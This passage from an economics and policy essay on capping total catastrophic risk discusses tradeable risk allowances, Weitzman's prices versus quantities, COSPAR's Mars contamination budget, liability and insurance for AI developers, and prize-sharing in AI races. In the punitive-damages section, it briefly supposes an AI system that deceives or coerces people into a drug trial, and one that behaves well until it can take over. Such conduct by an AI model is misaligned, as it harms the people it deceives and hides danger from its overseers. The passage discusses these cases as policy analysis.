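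A monthly cap may also encourage companies to spread the danger over more months. Gan separates the danger of building a stronger AI from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. The danger of building depends on how far the technology advances, so slower development doesn't reduce it. Slower development also adds months in which existing systems could cause a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches development from 18 months to 30 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under a cap on the total, the risk from those extra months would count against the company's limit.

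Gan also calculates that, in the main scenario, a monthly ceiling and a 30-month deadline together guarantee only that the risk of catastrophe is no more than about 77%. The simulated risk is much lower, at 8% or less under the safest policy Gan simulates, because danger stays below the ceiling for most of the period. But a regulator that wanted to guarantee a risk of no more than 8% would need to limit the total risk.

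A cap on all future risk lets actors choose when to use their shares. Saving pollution permits for later is called banking, and using future permits early is called borrowing. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, showed that in a simple two-period model, allowing both is never the best policy, because either a fixed price or a fixed quantity does better. But in that model the harm depends on how much firms pollute in each period. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests that banking is appropriate for pollutants that build up over time. The risk of ruin is more like these pollutants, because the probability of survival depends on the total risk, not on when people take it. Borrowing is more dangerous than banking, since one generation could use up the allowance of all later ones.

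### Trading rewards low estimates

The economic case for trade is that it moves allowance to the people who can do the most good with it without changing the total. The idea comes from pollution control, where the economist John Dales proposed tradeable permits in 1968.

Under the risk contracts, each actor estimates its own risk, whereas the amount of smoke a factory emits doesn't depend on its owner's estimate. Suppose an allowance for a one-in-a-billion risk costs $1 million. A laboratory that estimates its experiment's risk at one in a million has to pay $1 billion. If it estimates one in 100 million instead, it pays $10 million and saves $990 million. The experiment will almost certainly go well in either case, and if it does, no one can tell which estimate was right.

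Trading risk allowances favours low estimates even if everyone is honest, which makes it another case of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five laboratories want to run the same experiment, and their estimates of its risk are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest estimate will typically be about 14 times too low. The laboratory that made it needs the smallest allowance, so it can outbid the others, and a recorded total of one in a million then means an actual total of about 14 in a million.

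An independent assessor would remove the incentive to underestimate risk. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, with the same access as an employee, and regulators would average the estimates using the same weights for every company. The group expects companies to press the assessors to find low risks, and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could resist that pressure.

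Regulators can't judge the assessors by results either, because forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a billion both look correct until the world ends. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes surveying experts with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. This can encourage honesty without waiting for an outcome, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

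Trading might also undermine the total in other ways. One LessWrong commenter joked about financiers selling "brutally leveraged subprime asteroid extinction risk contracts" and lobbying governments to stop work on asteroid defence because it was bad for business. If traders could sell allowance they didn't own, the total would no longer be fixed.

### Punishing a breach

After ruin, nobody would be left to impose a penalty or pay it. Trout describes this as an extreme form of a familiar legal problem, in which the people responsible for a disaster can't pay for the damage. The threat of punishment therefore gives actors no reason to avoid destroying the world beyond their fear of dying with it.

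A regulator can still punish people for taking a risk without permission, because most such gambles end safely. The actor in the earlier example, who could gain L/200 from a 1/1000 gamble, where L is its loss from ruin, values the gamble at about 0.4% of L. If inspectors catch one in ten unlicensed gamblers afterwards, a fine of slightly more than 4% of L would make the gamble a bad bet. For an actor that values its life at $10 million and has nothing else to lose, the fine would be about $400,000, or eight times the gain it hoped for.

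Inspectors would have to show that the act was dangerous even though nothing happened, so a court would have to rely on risk estimates that experts might dispute. It would be easier to prove that the actor ran a listed type of experiment without a licence. For larger risks, even a reliably imposed fine isn't enough, because the first offence could destroy the world. The regulator would need to prevent those offences.

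### A hard cap or a price?

Instead of fixing the total, a regulator could charge a fee for each unit of risk and let actors decide how much to take. If the regulator knows everything about costs and benefits, it can get the same result either way. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when it doesn't. The advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is approximately

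Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here the quantity is the amount of safety. C″ is how fast the cost of additional safety rises, σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about that cost, and B″, which is zero or negative, is how fast the benefit of additional safety changes. A price is better if Δ is positive, that is, if the cost of additional safety rises faster than its benefit falls.

If people care only about expected losses, the formula favours a price over a hard cap, even when the danger is ruin. Avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk to 8 billion people is worth $80 million at $10 million per life. That value is almost the same whether the existing risk is zero or one in a million, so B″ is close to zero and Δ is positive.

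Suppose a thousand laboratories each want to run an experiment with a one in a billion risk. The regulator expects half of them to gain $100 million and half to gain $60 million. It can charge an $80 million fee for each experiment or issue 500 tradeable permits. The table gives the total gain minus the expected loss of life.

| What the laboratories gain | $80 million fee | 500 permits |
|---|---|---|
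| Half gain $100 million, half gain $60 million | 500 experiments, +$10 billion | 500 experiments, +$10 billion |
| All gain $100 million | 1,000 experiments, +$20 billion | 500 experiments, +$10 billion |
| All gain $60 million | No experiments, $0 | 500 experiments, −$10 billion |

The two policies do equally well when the regulator's forecast is right, but the fee does better when the forecast is wrong, because it lets through exactly the experiments worth their risk.

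But setting the fee requires putting a value on human survival, and people disagree about that value at least as much as about the right total. If the 10^17 future lives in Kent's example count equally, the fee for a one in a billion risk should be $1,000 trillion, which nobody could pay. If the regulator sets the fee far too low, nothing else limits how many people take the risk. Weitzman concluded that a badly chosen price can be disastrous more often than a badly chosen quantity, so planners may prefer fixed quantities to avoid very bad mistakes.

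A cap is also better than a fee if danger rises sharply at some threshold. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. A government that offers a price for flights may get too few, which would be a disaster, so it should order the number it needs. If a technology is safe below some level of use and catastrophic above it, a fee that is slightly too low could let use rise past that level.

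Another paper called *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026) makes a different case for limits. In Kang's model, a regulator knows the average harm from an activity but not who causes it, and wants the policy that does best in the worst case. A tax does badly if the people who cause the most harm are also the keenest to do it, because they will pay the tax and carry on. The best policy is then a ceiling on how much each person may do, as in laws that let people buy only one gun a month. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows that the keenest people do less harm than others. With dangerous technologies, the keenest people may well be those who underestimate the danger. That is a reason to doubt both taxes and tradeable permits, because those people would pay the tax or buy the permits, whereas a personal ceiling would limit what they could do.

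A regulator can also combine a price with limits on quantity, which can do at least as well as either alone, according to Weitzman's 2018 paper. In the example, the regulator could charge $80 million per experiment and stop selling licences when the total risk reached one in a million. The fee would allow all thousand experiments when they were worth the risk and none when they weren't, and the limit would still stop the next thousand if the fee turned out to be far too low.

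## Has a shared risk budget been tried?

Space scientists tried a shared risk budget in the 1960s to protect Mars from life carried there on spacecraft. If microbes from Earth spread across Mars, they could hide or destroy any native life, so one careless mission could spoil the search for life there for every country. That loss would be far smaller than the destruction of the world, but it would also be shared and might be irreversible. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability that all missions together would contaminate a planet, and gave each spacefaring nation a part of that total.

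### Dividing one chance in a thousand

NASA at first demanded completely sterile spacecraft. According to *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), it soon realized that conditions harsh enough to kill every microbe could also wreck the equipment. Scientists instead asked how small the chance of contamination had to be to be acceptable.

COSPAR began in 1964 with a limit for each spacecraft. A lander could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a single live organism, and an unsterilized flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) describes how a small study group in Florence reached the figure for landers. Each member present gave a best estimate of every quantity in the calculation. The only Soviet member was ill and missed the discussion.

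These limits did not cap the total risk. One forecast at the time was for 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. If they all ran the maximum risk, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 0.7%, and twice as many missions would roughly double it. A COSPAR subcommittee recommended a cap on the total in 1966, and COSPAR formally agreed to it in 1969, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). The cap of 1 in 1,000 matches an earlier proposal by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, who wanted a 99.9% chance of finishing a long series of biological experiments before anyone contaminated Mars.

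The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries together received 1.2 in 10,000. Two Cold War rivals thus accepted equal shares of a common limit, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to repeat the idea. But the division suited the 1960s. Europe, India, China and the United Arab Emirates have since sent spacecraft to Mars, and under the old shares they would have had to split 12% of the total with every other newcomer.

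NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among missions. Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, was allocated 4.5 in 100,000, according to Hall in *Planetary Quarantine*. The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, were each due to get 7.2 in 100,000. After the Mariner missions had gone well, NASA raised the Vikings' combined allocation to 20 in 100,000, which was 45% of the American share and 20% of the world's budget.

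If NASA was giving Viking the allowance that the Mariners no longer needed, it was restoring allowance after a safe outcome, a practice that *Risk Contracts* rejects.

### From a probability to a cleaning requirement

Engineers can't build a spacecraft to a probability, so they needed a formula that turned each mission's allocation into a number of microbes. In the version given by the National Research Council, the probability of contamination is

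P = N × R × P(survives) × P(arrives) × P(released) × P(grows)

N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilization, and R is the fraction that sterilization leaves alive. The other terms are the chances that a microbe survives the journey, that the spacecraft reaches the surface, that the microbe gets out of the spacecraft, and that it grows on Mars. Once the officer had fixed P and scientists had estimated the chances, the formula gave the R that the engineers had to achieve.

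A hypothetical lander has an allocation of 1 in 10,000, the figure Hall gives for each Viking launch. It is certain to reach the surface and carries 300,000 microbes before sterilization. Each microbe has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the trip and a 1 in 10 chance of getting out of the lander (both chances are invented). How much cleaning the lander needs then depends on the chance of growth, and scientists' estimates of that chance varied widely over the years.

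| Estimate of the chance that a microbe grows on Mars | Live microbes allowed at launch, on average | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (Jaffe, early 1960s) | 0.01 | 30 million times |
| 1 in 10,000 (US Space Science Board, 1970) | 100 | 3,000 times |
| 1 in 10 billion (upper limit for most of the surface, 1978) | 100 million | None |

The allocation is the same in every row, but the work left to the engineers ranges from nearly impossible to none. The National Research Council reports that estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978 and had little scientific basis. The Viking landers had sent back data by 1978, but the committee that chose the last figure in the table still did so "reluctantly", because the formula could not be used without a number.

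The requirement was supposed to change as knowledge of Mars improved, so the falling estimates weren't a fault in themselves, but nobody could say how wrong the latest one might be. In the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, from 1992, a later committee used an example to show how little the formula constrained anyone. A lander could carry about 100 billion microbes, or 100,000 on every square centimetre, and still meet the 1 in 1,000 limit. The example also uses up the entire world's allowance on one spacecraft, which suggests that people had by then largely stopped thinking of the limit as something to share.

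The formula also wrongly treated the microbes' fates as independent, by multiplying the number of microbes by the chance that one of them grows. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, pointed out that the microbes' fates depend on the same unknown facts about Mars, such as whether it has liquid water. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars is so hospitable that any microbe would thrive, and that otherwise none could. Releasing a thousand microbes then carries the same 1 in 10,000 risk as releasing one, but the formula gives 1 in 10. As with the laboratories that all run the same experiment, adding the risks errs on the side of caution.

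Harrison and North also doubted that even very sophisticated experts could directly judge a probability as small as 1 in 10,000. They recommended breaking the question into steps with more familiar odds, such as whether the spacecraft lands hard, where it comes down and whether there is water nearby. They added that countries could comply if COSPAR only wanted the formula's result to stay below some number, but that the result would then be an index of danger, not a probability. An index can still put the same limit on everyone who uses it, but they can't use it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable.

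### Was American caution wasted?

Caution cost the United States money and made its equipment less reliable, and the country knew little about what the Soviet Union was doing. Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) argued in *Planetary Contamination II* that American restrictions could not reduce the probability of contamination below the level that Soviet missions had already created, so much stricter standards for American spacecraft were illogical. They proposed that the United States estimate how many microbes Soviet spacecraft had delivered and would deliver, and limit its own contribution to some fraction of that number. Some AI developers now reason similarly about the risk they add to what their competitors create.

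Their premise was correct, but the conclusion follows only if Soviet missions had almost certainly contaminated Mars already. If, for example, there was a 10% chance that they had, and sterilization would remove a 1% risk from the American program, the combined risk would be 10.9% without sterilization and 10% with it. That reduction of 0.9 percentage points is nine tenths of what sterilization would have achieved if the Soviet Union had never launched anything. Sterilization should be judged by whether this reduction is worth the cost, even though it is small compared with the Soviet risk.

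Sagan and colleagues made essentially this reply. They accepted that further care was worth slightly less if Mars might already be contaminated, but thought this justified only a small change in policy. They compared Mars to a dry forest. If someone ahead of you throws in a lighted match, it may not start a fire, and you are not entitled to throw in many more, particularly if you are looking for the driest spots. American landers would be looking for the equivalent on Mars, the warm, wet places where microbes were most likely to grow.

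They also thought that Murray and colleagues had misunderstood quarantine, which was meant to keep out even one organism that might multiply, not to match the number of arriving organisms to the planet's resources. They expected a credible American sterilization program to influence Soviet behaviour, since it might make Soviet scientists more careful. The United States could help by sharing its methods, or even by sending the Soviet Union batteries that could withstand sterilization. They thought the proposal to relax quarantine would have the opposite effect.

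A rule that ties each country's risk to everyone else's also sets no fixed limit on the total risk. If each newcomer may add up to half the existing total, ten newcomers could multiply it by about 58, raising it from 0.1% to almost 6%.

NASA did not take the advice to relax. It heat-sterilized both Viking landers before launch.

### Could anyone check the Soviet share?

Outsiders could not check compliance well enough to enforce the limit. The best-documented case is Venus 3, a Soviet probe that apparently reached Venus in 1966. *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities* (Schalkowsky, 1966), a study for NASA, had to rely mainly on press reports. The Soviet Union said only after the flight that it had sterilized the landing capsule. It supplied no measurements, and some people doubted the claim.

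Schalkowsky estimated the probability that Venus 3 had contaminated the planet at between 5 in 100,000 and 1.5 in 1,000. Both figures use the same guesses about conditions on Venus, so the thirtyfold gap between them comes entirely from uncertainty about what had reached the atmosphere and how clean it was. By the higher estimate, this single flight had used up the allowance for a whole program of 100 missions, and more than three times the share that the Soviet Union later received. By the lower estimate, it had used about a ninth of that share.

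Murray and colleagues wanted the Soviet Union to release details of its trajectories and sterilization methods, and thought the United States should relax its own rules if the Soviets refused. The two countries exchanged some research. Hall, who worked at NASA, drew on a review by Soviet authors and wrote that officials in both countries tried to meet COSPAR's objectives. But each country monitored its own missions, and Hall lists only American allocations.

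Self-reporting continued long after the Cold War. COSPAR (2021) recommended that members describe the procedures and calculations for each flight within six months after launch. Such reports can help scientists interpret what they later find on Mars, but they come too late to stop a contaminated spacecraft from launching.

### Back to limits on each mission

In 1984, COSPAR adopted a NASA proposal to base its policy mainly on five categories of mission instead of the probability calculation. A mission's category depends on its destination and what it will do there. A spacecraft bound for a place of no interest to biologists needs no protection measures. A Mars lander needs careful cleaning, and one that will look for life needs even more thorough cleaning.

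The policy that COSPAR (2026) published in January still works this way. These are some of its current limits:

| Mission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mars flyby or orbiter | 1% chance of hitting Mars in the first 20 years and 5% in the next 30, unless it is as clean as a lander |
| Mars lander | 500,000 bacterial spores in total, of which 300,000 may be on surfaces |
| Mars lander looking for life | 30 spores on surfaces, or on the parts that handle samples |
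| Flyby, orbiter or lander at an icy world that may have a habitable interior | 1 in 10,000 chance within 1,000 years of carrying a live organism into an environment warm enough for growth |

None of these limits becomes stricter when more missions fly. Twenty ordinary Mars landers could each meet the rule and together deliver ten million spores. *JUICE*, the European spacecraft now on its way to Jupiter's moons, must keep its chance of contaminating Europa's ocean below 1 in 10,000, according to *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (2026). Ten missions at that limit would together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating the ocean.

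COSPAR still uses the old total as a guideline where it gives no more specific number, but no longer divides it among countries. In 1969 it had a single fixed period in mind, from 1968 to 1988. For Mars, the period now lasts 50 years from each launch, so every mission starts a new one. The policy is voluntary, although countries use it as a guide to their obligations under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

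COSPAR gained a quantity that engineers can measure. They can swab a spacecraft, heat the sample to kill everything except hardy spores, and count what grows in a dish over three days. A foreign inspector could repeat this test but could not observe the chance that a microbe will grow on Mars. The count is only a rough proxy. The National Research Council notes that such methods can miss 99% of the microbes in a population. The rule also no longer states how likely the spores are to grow, but anyone who thinks that 300,000 of them are few enough to keep the risk below a given level is still assuming something about that likelihood. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026), which still starts from Sagan and Coleman's formula, points out that nobody can know the chance of growth for a mixture of unidentified microbes.

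Astronauts will make the limits much harder to keep. A human body carries tens of trillions of microbes, and COSPAR accepts that a crew working on the surface of Mars cannot keep everything inside closed systems. But it insists that the goals of planetary protection should not be relaxed for crewed missions. The first country or company to land people there could release more microbes than all the robotic missions before it.

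### Falling satellites

Regulators of spacecraft that fall back to Earth have the opposite problem, because they can estimate the risk fairly well but do not cap the total. Engineers can estimate which parts will survive the heat, how large an area they will hit and how many people live below. US government guidelines allow each re-entering spacecraft up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone.

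The limit made sense when few satellites came down each year. There are now more than 10,000 working satellites, and many are built to last only about five years. If 10,000 satellites each came down with the maximum permitted risk, there would be a 63% chance of at least one casualty, the same as when a thousand people each take a 1/1000 gamble. Replacing them every five years would mean about 2,000 re-entries a year and an 18% chance of at least one casualty each year. With 50,000 satellites, there would be one casualty a year on average, even if every operator obeyed the rules.

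The real risk is probably much lower, because operators design many satellites to burn up completely and steer some of the others into empty ocean. But the guidelines don't require the risk per satellite to fall as the number of satellites rises. To keep expected casualties to one per century with 2,000 re-entries a year, regulators would have to tighten the limit for each satellite to 1 in 200,000, which they could still do after the first death.

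## Can liability, insurance or shared prizes replace a budget?

Taxes, liability, compulsory insurance and prize-sharing change what each actor can expect to gain or lose, but unlike a budget, they set no limit on the total risk. They all aim to make each actor weigh gains and losses as society would, so that nobody wants to take a gamble that is bad for the world.

The most direct method is a tax equal to the expected external cost, like the fee on risk that a regulator could charge instead of issuing permits. Suppose a company can earn $50 billion from an experiment with a one in a million risk of ruin. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, the tax is $80 billion, so the company declines because it would lose $30 billion by going ahead. The tax also encourages precautions that an untaxed company would have no reason to pay for. If the company could spend $10 billion to cut the risk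 to one in ten million, it would owe only $8 billion in tax and still make $32 billion.

A tax on risk alone can stop experiments whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. If the company captures only 2.2% of the value it creates, as Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, an experiment that earns it $50 billion is worth about $2.3 trillion to society as a whole. That is far more than the expected loss of $80 billion, yet the tax would stop the experiment if no precautions were available. To align companies' incentives with society's interests, a government would also have to pay them for the benefits they give to others.

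Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a tax suits climate change better than it suits AI. Governments can measure carbon dioxide emissions, even though they can't trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, it is hard to measure the risk a company's decision adds, but often possible to trace a harm to the system that caused it. He therefore prefers liability for AI, which makes a company pay after its system has hurt someone.

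### Damages for a near miss

Like a fine for exceeding a risk budget, liability damages would be impossible to collect after ruin and too large for any company to pay. A company worth $1 trillion that takes a 1/1000 risk of killing everyone imposes an expected loss of $80 trillion. Even if a court survived to take everything the company had, the company's expected loss would be only $1 billion.

This limit also weakens the incentive to take care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. Under strict liability, it must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, until its assets run out.

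| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to the developer | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic regime, but society does best with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing, and thinks it would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes. On these figures, it would do so only for the advanced regime. If that regime were enough to satisfy a court, the developer would pay $50 million for it rather than expect to lose $60 million. But if the court demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would keep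 the basic one and risk bankruptcy rather than spend $200 million.

Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge for the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, can't find enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, too large for anyone to insure. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

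In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the general formula for one victim's punitive damages is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss the developer could be expected to cause in cases where it can pay. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is high if the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also have made a catastrophe much less likely, and EA is the average of the same measure over all injuries. Without this adjustment, a developer could escape punitive damages by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

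The size of the award depends heavily on how CT is defined. Suppose the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this visible way. A $2 billion award would then cost the developer $200 million in expectation, a tenth of the harm it risked, so the award should be $20 billion. The formula gives that figure if CT is the loss expected beforehand, which is $1 million. But Weil suggests that courts could use the harm the system actually did, which is $10 million, and the formula would then give an award of only $2 billion.

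What companies can pay also limits near-miss damages. For a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of extinction, the award would be $80 billion, which a very large company might afford. For a 1 in 1,000 risk, it would be $80 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion couldn't pay the full award for any risk of extinction above about 1 in 80,000.

Weil concedes that the method works badly if developers expect few near misses. A system that behaved well until it could take over would cause no near misses for a court to punish. Existing law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial, that multiple would be 200. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing such damages on a harm that never happened, and he thinks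 legislatures are more likely than courts to allow this.

Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil replies that every policy needs such an estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This advantage is limited because N in the formula is the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident. Weil therefore lets experts use the accident only to decide which dangers to examine, and not to raise their estimates just because it happened.

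The prospect of a lawsuit may even make developers look less carefully for risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's internal tests can become evidence that it knew of a danger, so a company may prefer not to run them. This is a serious problem because society currently relies on these companies to discover what their systems might do. Courts could reduce it by treating a failure to test as a reason for higher damages, but they would have to know which tests a company had decided not to run.

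Liability also can't cover some of the harm that competition causes. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that Chinese laboratories learn from. Their progress puts pressure on OpenAI, which rushes and releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta responsible for that harm, although its decision made the race more dangerous.

### Insurance, and payment in advance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself couldn't deploy. Insurers want to prevent losses, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that car insurers offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive. But an insurer wouldn't pay after the end of the world either, so its premium would cover only accidents that people survive. The premium would be especially low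 for a system whose failures would probably either do no harm or kill everyone.

Rival companies could also insure one another. Under a proposal on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025), if one company caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would cover the excess, with riskier companies paying more. This would give them a reason to watch each other. But the arrangement wouldn't help much with very large harms, since five companies of equal size can pay only five times as much as one. Weil made the same objection to a commenter who wanted to spread liability more widely.

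In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that risking other people's lives without being able to cover the loss is a form of theft. He proposes that a developer pay everyone it endangers up front for permission to take the risk. At $10 million per life, a 1/1000 risk would mean paying $10,000 to each of 8 billion people. The name is misleading, as one commenter objected, because insurance pays out after a loss. The scheme is closer to the tax on external costs, with the revenue going to the people at risk.

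Soares suggested that prediction markets might supply the probability and that the premium should reflect the whole future that humanity could lose. One commenter used a far lower value for the world, twenty years of its economic output. Expert forecasters had put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%, so the companies would owe about $100 billion a year over 77 years. Counting 8 billion lives at $10 million each instead would raise this to about $3.9 trillion a year.

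The replies found several problems:

- There is no data from which to calculate the probability of an unprecedented event, so the premium depends on whose opinion counts.
- Some people would refuse any payment. One commenter would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but not for any sum if they already had $50 million. If everyone has to agree, one such person can block the project.
- Soares would let companies pay partly out of the wealth their AI might create. A company that had planned to keep 10% of the universe could offer to keep 9% instead, and continue exactly as before.

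Refusals would be less of a problem for small risks, because nearly everyone already accepts tiny chances of death for modest benefits. A government could also set a standard payment and stop asking for consent, but consent was much of the proposal's appeal. The last problem seems the most damaging, because a payment that is due only if the project succeeds slightly reduces the gain and doesn't make failure any worse. But the same commenter pointed out that if companies must pay in cash, the premium might prevent a project with a 0.38% chance of ruin and a 99% chance of a perfect future. Soares didn't expect anyone to adopt the scheme, and instead called for states to enforce a halt to AI development.

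### A liability of 2D or half the prize

Tan works out two remedies for the race in which players deploy too early because they fear losing. In the earlier example, deployment costs 1 and has a 0.5 chance of success, and each player loses 100 if it fails. The players deploy once the AGI is worth 2, but a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until it was worth 202.

One remedy is a liability, P, that only the leader pays if deployment goes wrong. When the follower gets nothing, the payoffs are

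Leader: qV − (1 − q)(D + P) − I

Follower: −(1 − q)D

D cancels as before, but P does not. Leading is better than following once V is above

[I + (1 − q)P] / q

The planner's threshold is [I + 2(1 − q)D] / q, so the two thresholds are equal when the liability P is 2D. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 2 to 202, consistent with Tan's result. A smaller liability helps in proportion, so a liability of 20 would raise it to 22.

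An ordinary tax would charge the leader only for the other player's loss, D. Tan needs a charge of 2D because his leader expects to suffer its own loss whether it leads or follows, and therefore ignores that loss. Charging 2D is correct only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival would wait, the leader counts its own loss again, so a liability of 100 is enough to hold it back until the AGI is worth 202, and a liability of 200 would hold it back until the AGI was worth 302.

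Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin or collect it afterwards. But he argues that liability would still deter a leader beforehand, even from existential risks, because the leader doesn't know whether a failure would be survivable and so can't rule out having to pay. That is true, but the deterrent comes entirely from the survivable failures. If half of all failures would end the world, the liability has to be 400 instead of 200 to have the same effect, and if all of them would, no liability is large enough. Taking the money in advance doesn't help if the leader gets it back after a success, because after ruin it has no use for the money.

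Tan's text also describes a better design than the one in his equation. The leader posts collateral and loses it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the equation, the leader loses the collateral only after a failure. If the loss is certain, the threshold becomes (I + P) / q, and collateral of 100 raises it to 202. A regulator can take this money while everyone is still alive. But the collateral then works as a fine for breaking a rule, and how much it improves safety depends on what the certifier requires.

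The other remedy is to give the runner-up a larger share of the prize, k. Setting the preemption threshold, I / [(1 − 2k)q], equal to the planner's gives

k = (1 − q)D / [I + 2(1 − q)D]

which is 50/101 in the example, or about 49.5%, in agreement with Tan's formula. Smaller shares achieve surprisingly little.

| Runner-up's share | AGI value at which the players deploy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
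| 40% | 10 |
| 45% | 20 |
| 49% | 100 |
| 49.5% | 202 |
| 50% | No value makes leading better than following |

Sharing has one advantage over liability. The same 49.5% gives a threshold of 202 whether the rival would deploy or wait, because leading, following and doing nothing are all worth zero at that value.

But the saviour premium easily undermines prize sharing. Even with a 49.5% share guaranteed to the runner-up, a player who thinks its rival has a 49% chance of success instead of 50% would deploy an AGI of any positive value. With a liability of 200 and no sharing, the same belief lowers the deployment threshold only from 202 to 200. This supports Tan's view that the two remedies complement each other.

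Liability can also protect people outside the race. If the players are two companies, the planner's figure of 2D leaves out everyone else's losses, but a regulator could add them to the liability. Sharing the prize removes the reason to hurry, but it doesn't make the companies count anyone else's losses. If they split the prize equally, both would gain from deployment once the AGI was worth a little over 200, however many bystanders it endangered.

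### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away much of any extremely large profits they might earn. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to distribute the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues added it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model to see whether it would also make developers more careful.

The clause makes losing to a rival less painful, since much of the winner's prize goes to good causes whoever wins, so firms have less reason to skimp on safety. Its effect depends on the share that firms pledge, τ, and on how bad they consider the donation compared with disaster, d. The clause multiplies the enmity between firms by

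(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the maximum capability is 2, and each firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as disaster. They like the good causes fairly well, so d is 0.2. The table applies the model's formulas, where a safe win is worth 1 to a firm that keeps the whole prize.

| Share pledged | Probability of ruin | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
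| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

Both firms do better by pledging the whole prize, because a prize they only partly value is worth more to them than one they may not survive to enjoy. They would accept a full pledge if d is at most about 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67, so firms would sign even if they disliked the donation more than a rival's victory. The pledge takes effect only if every firm signs, which prevents firms from leaving it to others but also lets a single firm block it.

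Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned how capable everyone was, but their formulas imply that the leading firm often would. In the example with a full pledge, the leader gets 0.80 if it keeps the promise. In 64% of races, it is more than 0.4 ahead in capability, so it could maintain a safety level above 0.8 even without the clause and would do better to withdraw. The danger is limited because a leader that far ahead has little reason to cut back on safety. If leaders could withdraw whenever it suited them, the overall probability of ruin would be only 0.8%, but the good causes would usually get nothing.

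After a successful deployment, any winner gains by breaking its promise to share the prize, and by then it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. If its rivals foresee this, the promise won't make them any more careful beforehand.

Tan offers the windfall clause as a way to share the prize with the runner-up, but in his game a donation to good causes is less effective than giving to the runner-up directly. Giving the runner-up one unit narrows the gap between winning and losing by two, because the winner loses one and the runner-up gains one. Giving a unit to a cause that both value equally narrows the gap by only one. To raise the threshold to 202, the winner would have to donate about 99% of the prize.

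### Who estimates, who enforces and who can ignore it

| Remedy | Who estimates the risk | Who enforces it | Across borders | If the actor doesn't care about money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tax | A regulator, beforehand | A tax authority | Actors can move to a country without the tax | Stops only those who can't raise the money |
| Near-miss damages | Juries and expert witnesses, after an accident | Courts | Countries would have to enforce one another's judgments | Little effect unless the damages bankrupt it |
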